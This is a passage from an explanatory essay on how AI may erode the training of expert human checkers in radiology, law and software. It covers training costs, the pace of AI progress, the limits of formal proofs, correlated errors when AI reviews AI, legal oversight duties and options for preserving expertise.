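A firm could pay for training under an agreement that a junior who leaves early repays some of the cost. Or, as Kellogg Insight suggests, juniors could agree to work for lower pay for a period after they qualify. Either arrangement lets people without savings pay later, an option that Garicano and Rayo's model rules out. But either can trap someone in a bad job, and California has banned most agreements that require workers to repay an employer if they leave, starting with contracts signed in 2026. Trainees may already bear most of the cost of becoming experts. Catrinescu estimates that a Dutch professional's expertise costs €433,000 to build and that the worker bears 93% of that, mainly through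 tuition, lost earnings and unpaid hours of study. The listed costs leave out the time seniors spend teaching, so the employer's share may be larger.

**Licensing rules** can require supervised experience before anyone practises independently. Graduates then have a strong reason to accept low pay to get that experience, and employers can't fill senior posts with people who skipped it. But such a rule doesn't reduce the cost of training. If the firm in the example still loses 85 on each junior, it may offer no posts, and graduates who can't find a post can't qualify. A compulsory residency for lawyers would therefore also need funding.

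Clients used to pay for much of lawyers' training through juniors' hourly fees, but they may refuse to pay for three days of contract review that AI can do in minutes. A firm could instead add a training charge to all its fees. If it earned 4,250 in fees for each trainee over the three years, a 2% charge would raise the missing 85. A bank that will need experienced lawyers for decades might agree to this, but a client with a single dispute has good reason to choose a cheaper firm that doesn't train anyone.

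Lovett proposes voluntary credentials for professionals who show that they can work without AI. These could help clients see what they are paying for, and trainees might accept lower pay to earn a credential. But the credentials would also show rival employers whom to poach, so firms might become less willing to pay for the training.

### Why medicine is better protected than software

An American medical graduate normally has to complete at least some residency before practising independently, and Medicare helps pay for it. A software company can let anyone write or review code, and no public programme pays it to take on juniors. If it stops training them, it can try to hire people other companies have trained.

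Lovett gives other reasons to expect skills to decline more slowly in medicine than in software. AI can do many of the tasks on which junior developers learn, and managers can easily divide software work into pieces to hand over. Hospitals are more cautious about letting skills decline because medical errors can cause immediate, visible harm. Medicine also has strong professional bodies that can set and enforce training standards. Lovett considers legal research and financial analysis more vulnerable than medicine too.

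Medicine's protections apply more to training posts than to what residents learn in them. Medicare's payments depend largely on how many residents a hospital trains, so a hospital doesn't lose money if its residents approve AI-written reports instead of reading the scans first. A public funder could withhold part of its payment unless the hospital showed that each resident had worked through a minimum number of cases without first seeing the AI's answer.

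## Will human expert checkers still be needed?

Training expert checkers is worth the money only if somebody will need them. An American radiologist trains for at least nine years after university, so a student who starts medical school in 2027 will qualify in 2036 at the earliest. By then, the AI that reads scans may make so few errors that a human check adds nothing, or other software may do the checking.

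### AI improves faster than people train

METR tracks AI's progress on software tasks with the *time horizon*, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Researchers calculate it by timing human experts on tasks of different lengths and estimating how an AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, as foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete measured in human working time, doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The best public models have reached about 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the trend lasted the five years of a radiology residency, the time horizon would reach about 1,400 years of full-time work. That figure is a good reason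 to distrust long extrapolations, but even two more years at this pace would take AI from three or four days' work to more than a year's.

The pace seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The time horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at this pace they grow by that factor in about four months. Progress could also speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a METR estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research.

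It is less clear that the trend applies to radiology or law. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. METR gave models tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models did improve, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

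Benchmarks may also overstate AI's ability in software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on METR's benchmark, with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If AI improved at real work as fast as it does on the benchmark, a gap of this size would delay it by only about a year and a half, which is short compared with a radiologist's training. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026, so the delay could be longer.

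### Skills that people could afford to lose

People have often given up skills without regretting it. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, mentions the scribes and copyists whom the printing press replaced. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) expect doctors to move on to harder problems, as mathematicians did once they had calculators.

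Printing presses and calculators rarely needed an expert to check their output. Anyone who can read can spot a badly printed page, and a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong. Oettl and colleagues argue that deskilling becomes a legitimate concern only once AI does a task completely on its own. This seems backwards, because losing a skill does the most harm while AI still needs someone to check it. They also say doctors will need deep medical knowledge to validate AI.

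An old skill can be worth keeping even when a very reliable tool does the same job. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars, then brought it back in 2015 because of concern that an enemy could disrupt GPS.

### What a proof leaves open

Software can sometimes replace the human check. A *formal proof* shows that a program has some property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test runs the program on only a few examples. Another program, the proof checker, confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

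Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude's proofs show that test programs built from these libraries exit without crashing or misusing memory, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They cover every input smaller than 64 MB, which is more inputs than any human reviewer could check.

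The proofs also rely on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. Keles (2026) warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a mistake in such a model can undermine the proof.

A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. A function that charges a 5% late fee when the customer agreed to 4% could still be proven never to crash. To catch that error, someone would have to put the 4% into the *specification*, the formal statement of what the program should do.

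AI can write specifications too, but it often gets them wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a test in which an AI tool had to translate this deliberately false claim into formal language:

if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51

If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 45, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The tool added a condition that x must be a whole number, but no whole number makes 3^x equal 5. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its first part can never happen, so the false claim became provable.

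Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that specialises in formal verification, so they have an interest in showing that it still needs experts. But the studies they cite support them. In one, the software accepted 89.5% of the formal statements an AI agent wrote, but only 60.5% of the statements had the intended meaning. In another, Claude had to specify how a real database, Etcd, keeps its copies consistent. Its answer largely reproduced the appendix of a well-known paper on the general method and had little to do with Etcd's actual code.

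So proofs move much of the human check from the code to the specification. This could save a lot of work if the specification is short, but someone still needs to know what belongs in it. For a queue that several parts of a program share, Tolmach and Klaus would have an engineer decide whether items must come out in order and what happens if memory runs out. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) says demand for proofs is rising partly because AI agents leave people with gaps in their understanding of programs. The same gaps could make people worse at specifying what those programs should do.

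Much professional work has no complete specification. Keles thinks there is no single mathematical definition of correctness for the parts of software that people see and use. An engineer could prove that radiology software never crashes, but nobody has a formula for what every early cancer looks like. A proof also can't show that a client should accept a contract's terms.

### When AI checks AI

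An AI reviewer doesn't need a formal specification, so it can check scan reports and contracts as well as code. There is little evidence on how well AI review works. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 scans and an AI reviewer catches 15 of them. Adding a second, equally good AI reviewer would leave only about one error if its misses are unrelated to the first's, but all five if it misses the same ones. Two models trained on similar data could easily miss the same errors, so adding reviewers may help much less than you would expect from their individual catch rates.

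A radiologist who catches only 60% of errors overall could still be useful by catching three of every five that the AI misses, but only if the two tend to miss different errors. A resident who learned from the AI to mistake crossing blood vessels for nodules would approve the same mistake in its reports. Practice without AI could therefore be valuable even after AI becomes more accurate than people, because it helps keep their errors different. A hospital could test this by giving radiologists a mix of correct reports and reports with errors that AI review missed, and measuring how many errors they catch.

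### Guesses and legal duties

Human checkers could concentrate on difficult cases if AI reliably flagged uncertain answers. But a language model's wrong guesses can sound as confident as its correct answers. This is a good reason to check today's models, but a weaker reason to expect that people will still need to check AI in 2036, because developers may have trained models to flag uncertain answers by then.

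Legal duties may last longer. A patient harmed by a misread scan can generally sue for negligence if a reasonably careful radiologist would have read it correctly, even if software drafted the report. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its facts and legal arguments. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) says that lawyers must also review AI output, and that how much review is needed depends on the tool and the task. Most programmers have no comparable personal duty.

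The EU's AI Act requires people with the necessary competence and training to oversee *high-risk* AI systems. They must be able to override the system, and its design must help them stay aware of automation bias. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules begin on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the EU postponed the rules for the listed uses by 16 months but left the oversight duty unchanged.

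The 2028 date will generally apply to radiology software. Ordinary contract-review and coding tools mostly aren't high-risk under the Act, so its oversight rule will do little to preserve expertise in those fields.

A legal duty to check AI's work doesn't ensure that the people checking it are able to do so. A hospital could have a poorly trained doctor approve every report, and the signature would look the same as an expert's. Legislators could also relax the duty if trials showed that human checks made care worse. So the law will probably require people to sign off AI's work for years, but it will protect expertise only if regulators and courts examine how well those people can check.

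### Three ways to prepare

A profession could let a skill go, keep a small corps of deeply trained checkers, or train everyone fully. Each choice makes sense under different conditions:

| | Let the skill go | Keep a small corps | Train everyone fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliability | AI's remaining errors do less harm than human checking would cost | Errors are rare, and AI refers most difficult cases to the corps | Serious errors remain fairly common and come without warning |
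| Correlated errors | Automated checks catch what the first AI misses, or people would miss it too | The corps catches many errors that AI systems share | Ordinary professionals catch many errors that AI systems share |
| Rebuilding time | Short, unless AI is very unlikely to need checkers again | Short enough for the corps to train others before a shortage does great harm | Long |

Rebuilding time matters because a profession that stops training is betting that it won't need the skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten years of training costs 10 in total and prevents a shortage that would cost 20 a year. Training is worthwhile if the chance of needing the checkers is higher than:

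cost of training / (yearly cost of shortage × years to rebuild)

If rebuilding takes nine years, this is 10 / (20 × 9), or about 6%. If it takes two years, the figure is 25%. So even a profession that is fairly confident in AI may be wise to preserve a skill that takes a long time to rebuild.

Most programmers no longer read the machine code that a compiler produces from their programs, although Keles points out that compilers have many bugs. They could also stop looking for memory errors in code that has a suitable proof of memory safety. A contract lawyer could stop comparing hundreds of leases with a standard form if independent AI reviewers caught nearly every difference. A radiologist might stop measuring tumours by hand. To stop reading scans altogether, radiologists would need trials showing that patients do as well with AI alone as with AI and a radiologist, and a plan for when the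 software fails.

People who stop maintaining a specialised skill may still want to keep some general ones. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Communications of the ACM that abilities such as verifying a calculation and analysing information should be "non-negotiable".

A small group of radiologists could read the cases on which two AI systems disagree. They would also need to read a random sample of the other scans without AI help, or they would miss errors that both systems make. They would need many routine cases to stay skilled, which fits Bainbridge's point that the most reliable systems may require the greatest investment in training.

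If the profession later needed more radiologists, the corps would have to teach them. Suppose each member can train two residents at a time and a residency takes five years. Even if nobody retired, a corps of 1,000 would grow to only 3,000 after five years and 9,000 after ten. A corps of this size is therefore an inexpensive way to prepare for a small shortage, but it would grow too slowly if AI suddenly had to be replaced everywhere.

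In law, a corps of lawyers could draft unusual contracts while other lawyers use AI for standard ones, as long as those other lawyers can recognise an unusual contract. Software may suit this arrangement best. A few engineers could write specifications and maintain security code and databases, while other developers direct AI agents and test the results.

Fully training everyone is easiest to justify in radiology. There is often no quick way to check whether a scan has been misread, an error can kill someone, and the skill takes years to rebuild. But very experienced radiologists followed wrong AI advice on many mammograms, so full training would also have to include practice at catching AI errors. If fully trained radiologists still caught few of the errors that AI reviewers miss, patients would gain little from the extra cost.

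The case for training everyone to check is more mixed for contract lawyers. A lawyer who works alone has no specialist checkers to turn to, and a missing clause may go unnoticed until a dispute years later. A large firm could more easily rely on specialists. Training every programmer to check all kinds of code is hardest to justify, because tests and proofs catch some errors and a team can often undo a bad change within minutes. Code that controls medical equipment or moves money is an exception, since undoing the change may not reverse the harm.

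A profession that trains everyone can switch to a small corps of experts by admitting fewer trainees next year, but rebuilding a lost skill takes longer, and there may be no experienced teachers left. So if the evidence on AI's reliability is still unclear, radiology has good reason to cut training more slowly than software development does.
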